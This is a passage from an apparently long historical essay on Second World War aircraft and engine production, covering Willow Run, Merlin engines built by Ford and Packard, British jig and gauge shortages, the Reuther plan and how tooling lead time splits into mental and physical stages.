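Willow Run averaged about 83 bombers a month between its fifth bomber, in late 1942, and its thousandth. In April 1944 it made 453. Ford advertised this rate as about one an hour, meaning working hours. The plant ran two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, so if idle hours are included, it finished a bomber about every 95 minutes. Assembly Magazine reports that the cost of each aircraft fell from $379,000 to $216,000, although experience would have lowered it even without better tooling.

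Assembly Magazine also gives peak output as 650 a month. According to The Henry Ford, which holds many of Ford's records, 650 was only a target. Ford spent years preparing for that rate, but the government cut its B-24 order before Ford could reach it. In all, Ford made 6,792 complete bombers and 1,893 kits.

### When the aircraft changed

Ford's complaint about changes was reasonable, though no manufacturer could expect the B-24 to stay the same for three years. The air forces had hoped to build a few proven designs without alteration, but crews needed more armour, guns and fuel, and conditions differed between Europe, the Pacific and the desert. Flight tests of the larger B-29 led to 900 design changes before large-scale production began. North American spent about two million engineering hours redesigning the B-25 over five years.

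Most changes were small. In Britain, two types in large-scale production each averaged six to ten important modifications a month from 1942 to 1944, but minor changes and corrections to drawings could run to several hundred a week when a type was new, and to 15,000 or 20,000 in all. If one in ten of these affected a tool, the tool room would have had 1,500 to 2,000 extra jobs.

British factories generally introduced changes during production and accepted some disruption. *British Military Aircraft Production 1935-1941*, an RAF historical study, describes an industry that kept considerable flexibility and did not organise purely for mass production. American factories more often kept the line running and sent finished aircraft to a modification centre, where other workers made the latest changes. The first centre opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. Twelve were working by July, and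 28 operated at one time or another.

This protected the assembly line but was a wasteful way to build an aircraft. Fitting a part might take minutes in the factory but hundreds of hours at a modification centre, where people often worked outdoors. In one case workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 to build. Some estimates put modification at 25 to 50 per cent of all the labour spent on American military aircraft, which seems far too high. The centres employed about 45,000 people at their peak, and about 28,000 more worked at two large air force depots in the European theatre, mainly doing modifications. These workers equalled less than 8 per cent of the 939,000 people making airframes in 1943. Other depots would raise that share, but Mensforth's estimate that modification sometimes added at least 10 per cent to the labour per aircraft is more plausible.

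### Moving the Merlin to Manchester and Detroit

Rolls-Royce made about half of all Merlin engines itself. According to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, its three factories produced 82,117, Packard in Detroit 55,523 and Ford's British company in Manchester 30,428.

Ford Authority's *Ford Once Redesigned And Built Rolls Royce Airplane Engines* (2023) retells a popular story about the Manchester factory from the memoirs of Stanley Hooker, who designed superchargers at Rolls-Royce. In it, Ford's engineers told Hooker they could not build an engine to the tolerances on the Merlin drawings because they were too loose. Hooker had assumed they were too tight. By his account, Ford then spent about a year redrawing the engine.

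The story is technically plausible. In an invented example, a drawing allows a hole to be 1.000 to 1.004 inches across and its shaft 0.996 to 1.000. Every shaft will go into every hole, but the gap may be anything from zero to 0.008 inch. A fitter with a tray of shafts can choose one that leaves the right gap, but an assembler on a fast line takes the next shaft, so both ranges must be narrow enough that even the worst-matched pair works.

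The story that Ford redrew Rolls-Royce's Merlin drawings to narrower limits rests essentially on one man's memory, and he was not a production engineer. In 1942 Oates described a Merlin factory where under 5 per cent of the workers were skilled, which suggests little hand-fitting by then. Ford may also have redrawn the drawings because British and American draughtsmen arranged the views of a part differently, so a worker used to one system could misread the other. Ford probably asked for narrower limits on some parts, but the story does not show that Rolls-Royce engines were hand-fitted throughout the war.

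The transfer of the Merlin to American production is much better documented. *Packard Builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin* (McCutcheon, 2026) compiles the US Army's letters and telegrams about it. Chrysler examined a Merlin in May 1940 and decided that designing a new engine would be quicker than producing this one. Ford's American company then began copying the drawings. It estimated that tooling would cost $23 million, on top of $43.5 million for 3,000 engines, and admitted that both figures were guesses. It wanted to order the tools at once and would guarantee only that its engines matched the drawings.

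At that price the tooling came to about $7,700 per engine for 3,000 engines, but it would have been about $2,600 per engine for 9,000, including 6,000 for Britain. Henry Ford refused to make engines for the British, which left the army's order too small to justify starting production. On 26 June 1940 officials told Ford's company to give its drawings, data and sample engine to Packard.

Packard started with drawings that had come through Ford in Michigan, and nothing in this correspondence indicates that they were the Manchester company's redrawn set. Packard then spent July negotiating changes with the army, largely over how the engine would connect to American propellers, generators, pumps and starters. Packard kept the Rolls-Royce arrangement where it could, so that the engines would also fit British aircraft. It wanted to save money by using an American starter motor, but that would have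 required too many other changes. The army insisted on American tests, and everyone agreed to check the highly stressed steel parts magnetically for cracks, which Rolls-Royce had not been doing.

Packard's work on the Merlin hardly amounted to a redesign, though some later accounts call it one. The first Packard Merlins had a two-piece cylinder block that was easier to make, but British engineers had designed it, according to Aircraft Production's *Packard-Built Merlins* (1943). Rolls-Royce also sent engineers from Derby to work at the factory. Packard kept British screw threads and reportedly had to make its own taps and dies to cut them.

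Packard's publicity photographs cover the forty weeks "from blue print to production". The label on Detroit Public Library's *Packard engineers checking a Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engine* dates the start of production to 2 August 1941, so the forty weeks began in late October 1940. Packard had been promised the drawings in June 1940, and counting from then, the transfer took about 57 weeks.

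It is also unclear when the redrawing ended. *Remanufacturing a Packard V12 engine*, a model engineers' forum thread, dates its end to late November 1940 and the first production engine to October 1941. But the label on Detroit Public Library's *Men working at drafting tables for production of Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX* describes draughtsmen adapting the design through the winter and continuing in a new building in late spring. The main drawings may have been ready in November, with corrections continuing while toolmakers worked. Similarly, Packard may have begun making parts in quantity in August and finished an engine from them in October.

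In the aviation forum thread *Spitfire/Hurricane etc and drop tanks*, someone who had overhauled Merlins recalls no material difference between Packard's engines and those from the Rolls-Royce factory at Hillington, near Glasgow. He adds that Packard had received gauges for every part. This is only one person's recollection, but a full set of gauges would have helped make parts interchangeable between factories 3,000 miles apart.

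### Who made Britain's tooling

Jigs and fixtures accounted for nearly half of the cost of tooling a British airframe, according to Hornby (1958), in *Factories and Plant*, an official history. On one bomber, assembly jigs alone came to 46 per cent. Aircraft firms made about half of their jigs in their own tool rooms and bought the rest. Mensforth gives the value of what outside firms supplied for aircraft:

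| Year | Jigs (£ million) | Gauges and similar tools (£ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 1940 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| 1942 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| 1943 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| Total | 28.0 | 7.7 |

Hornby's total for jigs and fixtures is slightly higher, at nearly £29 million. Mensforth thought tooling, including what the aircraft firms made for themselves, cost about £700 per aircraft built during the war.

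Jig making was part of the small tools industry, which grew even faster than machine tool building. The value of the industry's output rose from a little over £3 million in 1935 to £42 million in 1943, and the volume rose about eightfold. By then some 1,200 firms were selling small tools, though 300 of them made over 80 per cent of the output. Most firms were small, and of the 480 or so that made little else, only about 80 had more than 100 people working on small tools. Women made up over a third of the workforce at the main firms, compared with a fifth in machine tool building.

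Cutting tools made up more than half of output by value. Factories used them up quickly and by mid-1940 were short of milling cutters, twist drills and taps for cutting screw threads. Some firms then ordered twice or built up six months' stock. In August 1941 the Machine Tool Control set up regional committees to investigate. They found plenty of most standard cutting tools, but in the wrong places, and a real shortage of special ones. The committees arranged for firms to pass their surplus cutting tools to neighbours, although jigs are difficult to share in this way.

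Firms could share the work of designing and making jigs. The groups of factories that made the army's 6-pounder anti-tank gun pooled their tool rooms and divided the jigs among themselves. For the Oerlikon gun, one parent firm designed the tools and gave drawings to the others. Planners had split the machining into simple operations for people with little training, which required 1,000 jigs and fixtures before any modifications.

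### The shortage of gauges

Britain had suffered a severe gauge shortage in the First World War and prepared better for the Second. In 1937 the War Office approved a special factory for ammunition gauges. By shortly after the outbreak of war, two more had followed. The three factories and several other firms together prevented any serious shortage of these gauges.

Other gauges were harder to get. Orders soon exceeded what the specialist makers could produce, and firms without the necessary skill took some of the work. Making accurate gauges required thread grinders and jig borers (machines that drill holes in very exact positions), which were also scarce. The Machine Tool Control arranged more than £1 million of expansion, but the machines for many of the schemes took a long time to arrive. By April 1940 it had decided to let a panel of gauge makers direct the most difficult orders to firms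 that could handle them. In July the Minister of Supply appointed a Director of Gauges, Jigs and Tools, according to Hansard (1940), but his ministry would not tell Parliament how far production had fallen short.

Inspectors needed their own gauges, separate from those the factories used in production. In 1942 the army's chief armament inspector required more than 90,000 inspection gauges of several thousand types, and the Admiralty over 80,000. The Admiralty could make most of its gauges in its own factory, but the army's inspectors bought theirs from outside makers and sometimes had to borrow a factory's production gauges. If a borrowed gauge was worn or wrong, the inspector would pass the same bad parts as the factory had. At one stage several firms making the same aero-engine accessories had to share one set of gauges, which circulated constantly between them.

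### The argument in Parliament in 1943

By 1943 some British factories had more machine tools than they could use. On 17 February an MP named Hammersley asked Oliver Lyttelton, the Minister of Production, to switch firms from making machine tools to making jigs and tools, "where there is a serious bottleneck". Lyttelton answered that jigs and tools did "not in general constitute a serious bottleneck" (Hansard, 1943). He said that demand was heavy but output had been rising, and that the government was already switching firms where it helped. Hammersley replied that some machines stood idle for lack of jigs and tools. Lyttelton did not accept that this was generally true, but he agreed that specialised tools were in seriously short supply.

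Hammersley asked again on 5 May, this time about tools and equipment for machine tools. Lyttelton said he knew of no general shortage and blamed contractors for ordering more fittings than they needed (Hansard, 1943). Hammersley answered that some makers were "completely snowed under with orders" and that one essential tool had a waiting list of over six months. Lyttelton offered to look into the case if Hammersley sent the details.

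Lyttelton and Hammersley could both have been right. Small tool output rose from £35.8 million in 1942 to £42.2 million in 1943, while machine tool output fell by about £3 million, which fits Lyttelton's claim that capacity was moving in the right direction. Mensforth also thought that airframe factories had always had enough equipment and were short first of labour and then of materials. But he wrote that a lack of labour limited how much tooling a firm could finish in a given time, and outside firms supplied only 7 per cent more aircraft jigs in 1943 than in 1942. A factory could still wait six months for one tool while national output rose. Hammersley seems to have found real shortages, but he gave no evidence that they were holding back war production as a whole.

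### Elaborate or simple tooling

Toolmakers were in short supply, so tooling more elaborate than a job needed was a serious waste. A special die might save thousands of hours of semi-skilled work, but making it took skilled hours that the factory needed before it could start production. A machine that stretched curved fuselage parts into shape cut one job from seven hours by hand to 20 minutes. But Mensforth found that below about 250 aircraft a month, hand-pushed trolleys gave almost all the benefit of a mechanical conveyor. Willow Run, which planned for more than twice that rate, installed 136 conveyors.

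The basic calculation is simple:

break-even number of aircraft = extra cost of tooling ÷ (hours saved per aircraft × hourly wage)

The wage below is Mensforth's average of 2s. 6d. (£0.125) an hour. The other figures are invented for illustration, although the tooling costs and hours are within the range found for real aircraft.

| | Simple tooling | Elaborate tooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of tooling | £1 million | £2 million |
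| Labour per aircraft | 12,000 hours | 8,000 hours |
| Start of production | Month 0 | Month 4 |
| Output with the same workforce | 100 a month | 150 a month |
| Stoppage for a major design change | 1 month | 3 months |

Elaborate tooling saves 4,000 hours, or £500, on each aircraft, so it recovers its extra cost of £1 million after 2,000 aircraft. Britain built only about 650 Fulmar naval fighters but more than 19,000 Spitfires and Seafires, so whether the tooling was worthwhile depended heavily on the aircraft.

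In wartime the delivery date usually mattered more than the cost. The factory with simple tooling has made 400 aircraft before the second factory starts production. The second factory then gains 50 a month and catches up in month 12, when each has made 1,200. If a major design change arrives in month 8, the second factory does not catch up until month 19, when each has made 1,800. A government that expects an invasion within the year should choose the simple tooling, with or without the design change.

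The example assumes that the labour per aircraft stays constant, but workers get faster with practice. American manufacturers reckoned that each doubling of the total number built cut the labour per aircraft by about 20 per cent. If elaborate tooling saves a third of the hours on every aircraft, it saves fewer hours on later ones, and the investment takes longer to recover.

Savings that came from making more aircraft can also be wrongly credited to tooling. Mensforth describes two British factories building the same aircraft with very similar equipment. One made 15 a week and the other 55, and the busier one used about half as many hours per aircraft. Its workers could specialise more and had more practice. Higher output probably explains some of the American advantage in labour too.

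A firm could also choose different tools for different parts of the same aircraft, such as a steel die for a bracket that was unlikely to change and a wooden punch for a wing rib that was likely to change. Better methods of making cheap tools also narrowed the gap between cheap and expensive tooling. By the end of the war, some factories printed the outline of a part directly from the loft drawing onto a steel sheet, cut the sheet to make a punch, and paired it with a die of soft zinc alloy. Others made cutting dies from strips of sharpened steel set in wood, a method borrowed from the printing trade. People who were not toolmakers could assemble these dies from standard, ready-machined parts.

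## Whether existing machines could have done more of the work

A factory can often adapt a machine to work it was not designed for by fitting a different fixture and new cutters. A country short of machine tools could therefore make tooling for the machines it already owned instead of waiting for new ones. It could also run those machines for more hours a day. Critics in the United States and Britain argued that their industries were neglecting these options. If they were right, part of the shortage came from poor organisation.

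### Reuther's plan for 500 aircraft a day

Walter Reuther directed the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers union. In December 1940 he proposed that the American car industry build 500 fighters a day, all of one design, on machinery that stood idle for much of the year. The plan survives in Wayne State University's *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files* (1940). According to Reuther, car makers ran at 80 to 90 per cent of capacity for only a few months, and at about half over the whole year. Nash could have built its annual output in about 50 working days and Dodge in 111. Even at the peak of the season, Chevrolet was making 347 engines an hour when it could have made 470. Reuther argued that if the industry spread production evenly over twelve months, it could make just as many cars and free much of its machinery for aircraft.

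The new aircraft engine factories were ordering the same basic types of machine, such as gear cutters, grinders and turret lathes. Reuther wanted to make only the tooling and a few special machines needed to adapt the idle ones. He expected production to start in six months, whereas a new factory would take at least 18. A board with equal numbers of government, management and labour representatives would divide the parts among the car plants, and workers would assemble the engines in an empty Hupmobile factory in Detroit.

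Reuther's best point was probably about toolmakers. The car industry employed more than 25,000 toolmakers, designers and related craftsmen while it prepared each year's models, then laid off thousands of them. Reuther counted about 5,000 tool and die makers out of work that December and another 2,500 doing ordinary production jobs. The industry's largest die shop, at Fisher Body, had employed 1,400 people at the peak of the 1940 season but was down to 175, working short weeks. He estimated that postponing new car models by six months would free 12,000 to 15,000 skilled people. The union had an interest in finding work for its members, but if these figures were even roughly right, aircraft firms could have met part of their shortage of toolmakers by sending the work to Detroit.

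Some officials in Washington liked the idea. Jerome Frank, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, questioned Reuther for several hours with a group of colleagues and told President Roosevelt that they were all "greatly impressed". Frank warned that the car companies would begin tooling up for their new models within weeks. But Time reported that Roosevelt gave the plan "a polite brush-off" in public and that car makers inspired hostile stories in the press. According to The Nation's *Time for Another Reuther Plan*, a much later comment, executives also saw the proposal as an attempt to weaken their control of their companies.

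### The objections to the plan

In a radio broadcast that month, printed in *Speeches; Aircraft Production* (Reuther, 1940), Reuther called the aeroplane, from certain points of view, "only an automobile with wings". His critics replied that a typical car engine delivered about 100 horsepower, while a combat aircraft needed a very light engine delivering well over 1,000. The union's research department collected their objections from the newspapers. One was that the machines used to make car engines would have to be completely rebuilt, including their bases. Another was that the car makers' forging hammers struck a 12,000-pound blow, while aircraft engine parts needed a 40,000-pound one.

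The critics' point about the hammers was sound, because a fixture cannot make a hammer strike harder. Reuther had claimed that Chevrolet's Detroit forge could supply all the forgings for 500 aircraft engines a day and still make enough for a million cars a year. That looks doubtful if the critics' figures were right. Their claim that car machinery was not accurate enough was weaker, since General Motors was already making some of the most difficult parts of the Allison aircraft engine on retooled Cadillac machines.

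Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, a paper for automotive engineers, compared the Allison and Cadillac engines. The Allison's connecting rod took 93 operations and the Cadillac's 25, but their crankshafts took 80 and 62. If every operation took equally long and every machine suited the new work, machines that had been making 100 Cadillac connecting rods could make 27 Allison ones in the same period, and those that had been making 100 Cadillac crankshafts could make 78 Allison ones. A factory that switched from the Cadillac engine to the Allison would have had too few machines for the rods, even with all its equipment in perfect order.

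Reuther's target of 500 planes a day was also far too high. It came to about 150,000 a year, according to a report in the Auckland Star (1940), while the whole country built about 96,000 at its peak in 1944, although many of those were much larger than a fighter. Critics estimated that the plan would take a million workers, when the car industry employed about 443,000. They also pointed out that most of the labour in an aircraft went into assembly, so using idle presses would save relatively little of it. Defence production experts in Washington added that there was not enough aluminium, according to the Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941), and aluminium did delay several aircraft that year. The six-month timetable was also unrealistic. Packard, one of the most capable engine makers in the country, took about 57 weeks to start producing the Merlin after the government promised it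 the drawings.

A more modest plan could have worked, in which the car industry postponed its new models in January 1941 and put its toolmakers to work on tooling for aircraft factories or on machine tools. It later did some of this. The Office of Production Management asked Fisher Body to build 100 very large planing machines because the usual builder could not make enough, and people who normally made car dies assembled them. In 1941 the car makers also agreed to cut their output for 1942. Time estimated that this released 70,000 skilled workers, and a further concession two days later added $35 million worth of "machine tooling". The workers were probably more valuable than the tooling, which was worth only 4 or 5 per cent of what American machine tool builders shipped that year.

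### What the conversion of 1942 showed

After Pearl Harbor the government ended car production, and the argument about how many machines could be reused became a practical one, as well as a dispute over who deserved credit. In March 1942 Reuther debated Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Motors (not the man of the same name who later chaired the Aircraft Production Board), on whether the industry had converted as fast as it could, according to a newspaper report in Wayne State University's *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942). A magazine article in the same collection criticised both sides. It said that union leaders were now claiming to have called for full conversion a year before anyone else, although Reuther's plan had covered only idle capacity. It also said that management had brought columnists to Detroit to see the difficulties instead of admitting that Reuther had a point.

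Accounts differ widely on how much existing machinery could be reused. Geschelin described car plants in general as converting to war work "with virtually no new machine tools". Ford, however, had found that its existing machines covered about a tenth of what it needed for Pratt & Whitney engines. The product probably explains much of the difference. Car plants could make trucks with little change, and could make many smaller parts for tanks and guns on standard lathes and milling machines. A large aircraft engine needed mostly new equipment. *Conversion*, a government pamphlet, estimated that the machines and people that had produced $20 billion worth of goods in the previous year could be converted. But the figure was a forecast, and the pamphlet was meant to encourage manufacturers.

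Time reported that, six months into the war, the car industry had agreed to build 75 per cent of the country's aircraft engines and 40 per cent of its tanks, and was working three shifts a day. These figures came from the industry's own council. They also include output from new plants with new machines, such as Ford's engine factory and Chrysler's tank arsenal, so they don't show how much the old machines contributed.

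Ristuccia and Tooze, in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, report from surveys of American factories that the metalworking industry had 896,000 machine tools at the beginning of 1940 and 1,518,000 at the end of 1944. Even if factories had scrapped a tenth of the older machines, more than half of those in use at the end of 1944 dated from before 1940. These older machines must therefore have done a great deal of the war work, although the newer ones were probably more productive.

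It is hard to judge whether the car industry's machines could have started war work sooner. In January 1942 the New International, a Marxist magazine, cited a union survey that found only 35 per cent of the industry's machine tools in use. How much spare capacity this shows depends on what the union counted. A machine that runs 60 hours a week is in use for 36 per cent of the week's 168 hours. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, gives about 35 per cent as typical before and after the war, measured this way. If the union counted hours, the survey found a normal working week, with most of the idle time at night.

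### Second shifts in Britain

British machine tool builders left most of their machines idle at night too. In September 1940 about half of 242 major firms had a second shift, but even at the larger firms it employed an average of only 17 per cent of the workforce. No more than 30 per cent of the industry's machines ran for more than one shift, compared with between 55 and 65 per cent in munitions factories.

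For every 100 machines, the builders therefore got about 130 machine-shifts a day, compared with 155 to 165 in munitions factories. Matching the munitions factories would have given them 19 to 27 per cent more machine time. If output had risen in proportion, they would have made roughly 12,000 to 17,000 more machines a year at the 1940 rate, well above the 7,000 that the Ministry of Aircraft Production was waiting for in August 1941.

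This is an upper limit, because builders also needed skilled people to scrape and fit the parts that the extra shifts produced. Not every idle machine was wasted, since many firms used the second shift mainly to make parts that were holding up the rest of the factory. The variety of work in a typical firm also made it hard to keep every machine busy.

The American officials who criticised the builders in October 1941 were right that the machines could do more. But the firms could not staff extra shifts until they had trained many more people, which took until late 1942. By then three-quarters of firms had a second shift, and some of the larger ones could run 70 per cent of their machines during it. Across the industry, extra shifts still accounted for no more than a fifth of machine hours.

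### Beaverbrook's case against more machines

In December 1941 Lord Beaverbrook claimed that Britain needed no more machine tools, except replacements and some special machines. Aircraft factories had received over 30,000 new machines that year, and he wanted firms to work what they had "night and day". His claim implied that at least half of the 32,000 machines the Ministry of Aircraft Production wanted for its 1942 bomber programme were unnecessary.

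In its reply, the ministry defended double-shift working at 165 per cent utilisation, which presumably meant the second shift would do 65 per cent as much work as the first. The disagreement was therefore about how much more work a factory could get from its machines at night.

If Beaverbrook had cancelled 16,000 machines and made up the lost work entirely on the 32,000 delivered in 1941, utilisation of those machines would have had to rise by half, from 165 per cent to about 248 per cent, or nearly two and a half full shifts. Few factories could have found the workers. The increase would have been much smaller if the older machines had shared the load, and on total machine hours alone Beaverbrook may have been roughly right.

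His argument was weaker on types of machine. Most of the new demand was for engines and propellers, which needed many special machines. Running lathes for longer could not make up for a shortage of gear-cutting machines, for example. During 1942 the Machine Tool Control took over the technical checking of all the ministry's requests and pressed for three shifts on the scarcest machines. This was a sensible compromise because it put the available night workers where they could raise output most.

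### Engineers who replanned the work

A factory can also get more from its machines by changing how it uses them. From late 1941 the Machine Tool Control had a section for this purpose. When its engineers checked a firm's application and insisted on a more suitable type of machine, they often raised efficiency by as much as 50 per cent. A gain of that size would let a firm produce the same output with a third fewer machines. This was the best result, and the average gain was presumably lower.

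For some important products, the Control sent a team to replan the whole process. Each member specialised in one kind of operation, such as milling or grinding, and a leader coordinated their work. Teams studied the layout of machines and the order of operations for the Hispano-Suiza aircraft cannon and airframes. They moved machines from one contractor to another, simplified what each firm made, and reported inefficient firms to the ministries. Some investigations saved large numbers of machines and workers.

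In September 1941 the Control also created the Emergency Machine Tool Utilisation Corps, a group of about 120 expert demonstrators and operators from the machine tool trade. They worked in some 40 squads, which spent up to three months at a factory training its workers or getting new machines running. In 1943 they helped about 130 important factories.

These schemes are good evidence that firms were using some machines badly, but the Control could never find nearly enough planning engineers to help the thousands of firms doing war work. These engineers could also have designed tooling or built machine tools, so even the effort to use machines better drew on skills that were already scarce.

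### More machines per worker in Germany

If the number of machine tools had determined a country's output, Germany should have done extremely well. Ristuccia and Tooze compared Germany with the United States. For Germany, they used unpublished censuses from 1935 and 1938, extended with later sales and industry figures. The censuses covered 174 types of machine and apparently every metalworking plant with more than five employees. For the United States, they used surveys that *American Machinist* ran every five years. These were large samples, which the magazine scaled up according to the number of workers in each industry.

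| | United States | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines, 1930 | 1,047,797 | 702,011 |
| Machines, 1940 (US) and 1938 (Germany) | 940,829 | 989,852 |
| Machines, January 1945 | 1,517,518 | 1,565,394 |
| Metalworking output, 1944 (1929 = 100) | 382 | 325 |
| Metalworking employment, 1944 (1929 = 100) | 233 | 222 |

By 1945 German metalworking had 47 per cent more machines per worker than American metalworking. Yet since 1929 the United States had nearly quadrupled its output while increasing its number of machines by about 45 per cent, whereas Germany had more than doubled its number of machines and slightly more than tripled its output.

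The two historians divide this growth into contributions from machines, workers and everything else:

growth in output = 0.3 × growth in machines + 0.7 × growth in workers + remainder

Economists call the remainder total factor productivity. For the United States from 1929 to 1944, on a slightly narrower set of machines, the sum is:

2.82 = 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 1.33 + 1.78

Additional machines therefore account for about 4 per cent of American growth and the remainder for 63 per cent. In Germany the shares were 17 and 45 per cent. The remainder covers better methods and the economies of making one product in large numbers. It also includes longer hours and extra shifts, because the calculation counts machines and workers but not the hours they worked.

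The machine tools that American factories bought during the war cost almost three times as much, on average, as those that German factories bought. Less than a fifth of the gap came from Americans choosing more expensive types. Wartime shortages and differences in what the price included probably explain some of the rest, but the typical American machine was probably also larger, faster and more powerful. A count of machines therefore understates how much equipment the United States added.

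The types matter most for the question of shortages. In 1945 Germany had nearly three times as many ordinary engine lathes per worker as the United States, but less than a third as many multi-spindle automatics. American buyers concentrated on particular types:

| Type of machine in the United States | Number in 1945 | Multiple of 1940 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thread grinders | 5,941 | 7.8 |
| Honing and lapping machines | 16,134 | 6.7 |
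| Shaper-type gear cutters | 12,367 | 6.7 |
| Precision boring machines | 15,636 | 6.3 |
| Centreless grinders | 14,769 | 4.8 |
| Internal grinders | 27,077 | 4.4 |
| All machines | 1,517,518 | 1.6 |

Ristuccia and Tooze call these six types "bottleneck tools" and suggest that output could not have grown without them. They numbered about 92,000 machines, or 6 per cent of the total. American factories could get much more work from their ordinary lathes and presses, but they needed several times as many thread grinders and gear cutters. This fits the complaints of 1940 and 1941, when firms with most of their equipment in place were waiting for a few scarce machines. The comparison with Germany cannot prove the point by itself, because bombing, forced labour and other wartime disruption also held down German productivity.

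### Did pressure make factories more productive?

When a factory cannot get more machines, its managers have a strong reason to make better use of the ones they have. Ilzetzki tested whether this happened in American aircraft plants, using monthly reports on 61 plants and 83 models. The government tended to give orders to plants that were already productive, so he could not simply compare busy plants with quiet ones. He instead used changes in demand that had little to do with any one plant. For instance, if the air forces wanted more bombers for strategic reasons, orders rose at most bomber plants. He predicted each plant's demand from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all the other plants.

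On average, a 1 per cent rise in demand increased output per hour of labour by about a third of 1 per cent within a year, and total factor productivity by a similar amount. A factory that had to build 10 per cent more aircraft would therefore have become about 3.3 per cent more productive, but would still have needed about 6.5 per cent more labour and plant.

The gains were larger in plants that had been using their capacity most heavily at the start. Output per hour rose about 60 per cent more than in the other plants, and total factor productivity about twice as much. These plants seem to have been more likely to adopt production-line methods, and they kept absenteeism down better as demand rose. They also moved about a tenth of their production hours to other plants within six months, so they relied partly on other plants' machines. The final version of Ilzetzki's *Learning by necessity*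 reached the same main conclusion.

These results are less informative about the worst of the machine tool shortage. The reports cover aircraft assembly from 1942, when many plants had already received most of their equipment, and they leave out the engine factories that needed machine tools most. An engine plant without gear grinders has fewer ways to raise output than an assembly plant, which can rearrange its line or send work elsewhere. The main measure of capital was also floor space, although allowing for investment in equipment made little difference to the results.

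The economic historian Alexander Field takes a much gloomier view, arguing in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* that American manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945. He mainly blames the sudden switch to products that manufacturers had little experience making, and then the loss of nearly all the country's natural rubber after Japan's conquests.

Field and Ilzetzki could both be right. A factory might score 100 for productivity when it makes cars, drop to 40 when it switches to aircraft, and then improve to 80. Ilzetzki would find that its productivity had doubled, because he follows the same aircraft at the same plant, while Field would find a fall of 20 per cent, because he compares the factory with its prewar productivity.

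The two studies also cover different years and industries. Ristuccia and Tooze stop in 1944, at the peak, and count only metalworking, whose output fell by a quarter between 1944 and 1945. Field covers all manufacturing and includes 1945. His figures are a poor guide to how well an aircraft plant was running in 1944, but they are a useful reminder that switching products was expensive even when the machines could do the new work. Reuther's plan would not have avoided that expense, but it would have moved some of it to 1941, when a mistake in Detroit would mostly have reduced car production.

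## Which parts of tooling lead time are mental work and which are physical

Retooling a car factory for aircraft took months even when its machines could do the new work. Someone had to design each fixture, find a toolmaker with time to make it, cut and fit the metal, install the fixture and correct it when the first parts came out wrong. Computers can greatly speed up the mental work in this sequence, but a furnace still takes hours to harden a die. The time computers can save therefore depends on how much of the lead time is mental work.

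### Five stages of lead time

Design and planning are almost entirely mental work. They cover the production drawings, the order of operations and the design of each jig, fixture, die and gauge. Mensforth reports that a British night fighter took 100,000 engineering hours to reach its first flight and another 211,000 to complete the production drawings. About two-thirds of those hours came after the first flight, when engineers mostly had to describe the aircraft well enough for a factory to build it.

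Mental work could be slower than physical expansion. Mensforth found that Britain could raise the output of a scarce raw material faster than aircraft firms could redesign their products to use a different one. According to a study cited in *The Production Record*, one of the main limits on wartime expansion was the time aircraft companies took to hire managers and form them into working teams.

Jobs can wait for capacity because of bad scheduling or too few machines. British committees investigating the shortage of cutting tools in 1941 found plenty of standard tools in the wrong factories. Better planning could have prevented this misallocation, but no schedule could have made up for the lack of automatic lathes.

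Sometimes a worker could avoid waiting for the tool room. In May 1942 American Machinist carried a Warner & Swasey advertisement about J. H. Medling of Aro Equipment in Cleveland, who had to hold small washers accurately on a lathe. The usual solution was an arbor, a shaft that grips a part by its hole, but the tool room would have had to make one. Medling devised a simple plug instead and started work without waiting. Warner & Swasey was selling lathes and had good reason to publish a favorable story, but the idea is sound and probably took little time to carry out.

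Making the tooling was mostly physical work. Toolmakers cut, hardened and ground the metal, and each step took time however good the drawing was. Their skill combined judgement with dexterity. A fitter scraping a lathe bed had to read the pattern of blue dye, decide how much metal to remove, and remove exactly that much. An expert standing beside a beginner could supply the judgement, but the beginner might still dig the scraper in too deep.

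Transport and installation are also physical work, though they require a little planning. Packard's huge boring machine, for example, needed its own pit before it could operate.

Trial and correction involves both mental and physical work. Someone has to work out why a part is wrong, then alter the die and press another part, which takes a toolmaker and a machine. Mensforth thought aircraft design was still too inexact for a firm to risk large-scale production on its first drawings. Some of the necessary information did not exist until someone had tried to make the part.

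The War Department had wanted to move some of these trials into peacetime. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, it had tried since 1927 to get approval for "educational orders", contracts for small quantities of a weapon to test whether a company could make it. The department expected tooling to be one of the main problems these orders would expose. The orders would not have made toolmakers work faster, but a firm that had already corrected its first fixtures would have started the war several months ahead.

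### A twelve-month example

Wartime records rarely divide lead time into these stages. According to *New Fighters For Late 1950's Must Be Designed Now*, an early-1950s article in the aircraft industry newsletter *Planes*, a jet fighter ordinarily took about 48 months from the first idea to the first production aircraft. After one year it would exist only as a mock-up, and after two, experimental models could be in production. These are stages in developing an aircraft, and they do not show how long its tooling waited in a queue or took to make.

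The shares below are therefore invented for illustration. They describe a set of tooling that takes twelve months, and each column adds an improvement to the previous column.

| Stage | Months at first | Thinking almost instant | Waiting also halved | Making and trials also halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design and planning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting for capacity | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Making | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
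| Transport and installation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trial and correction | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Making the design work almost instant saves three months. Better scheduling saves two more, and simpler designs that need half as much machining and half as many trials save another two. The factory gets its tooling in five months instead of twelve, but four of the seven months saved come from using mental work to shorten other stages.

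The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding more processors to a computer:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

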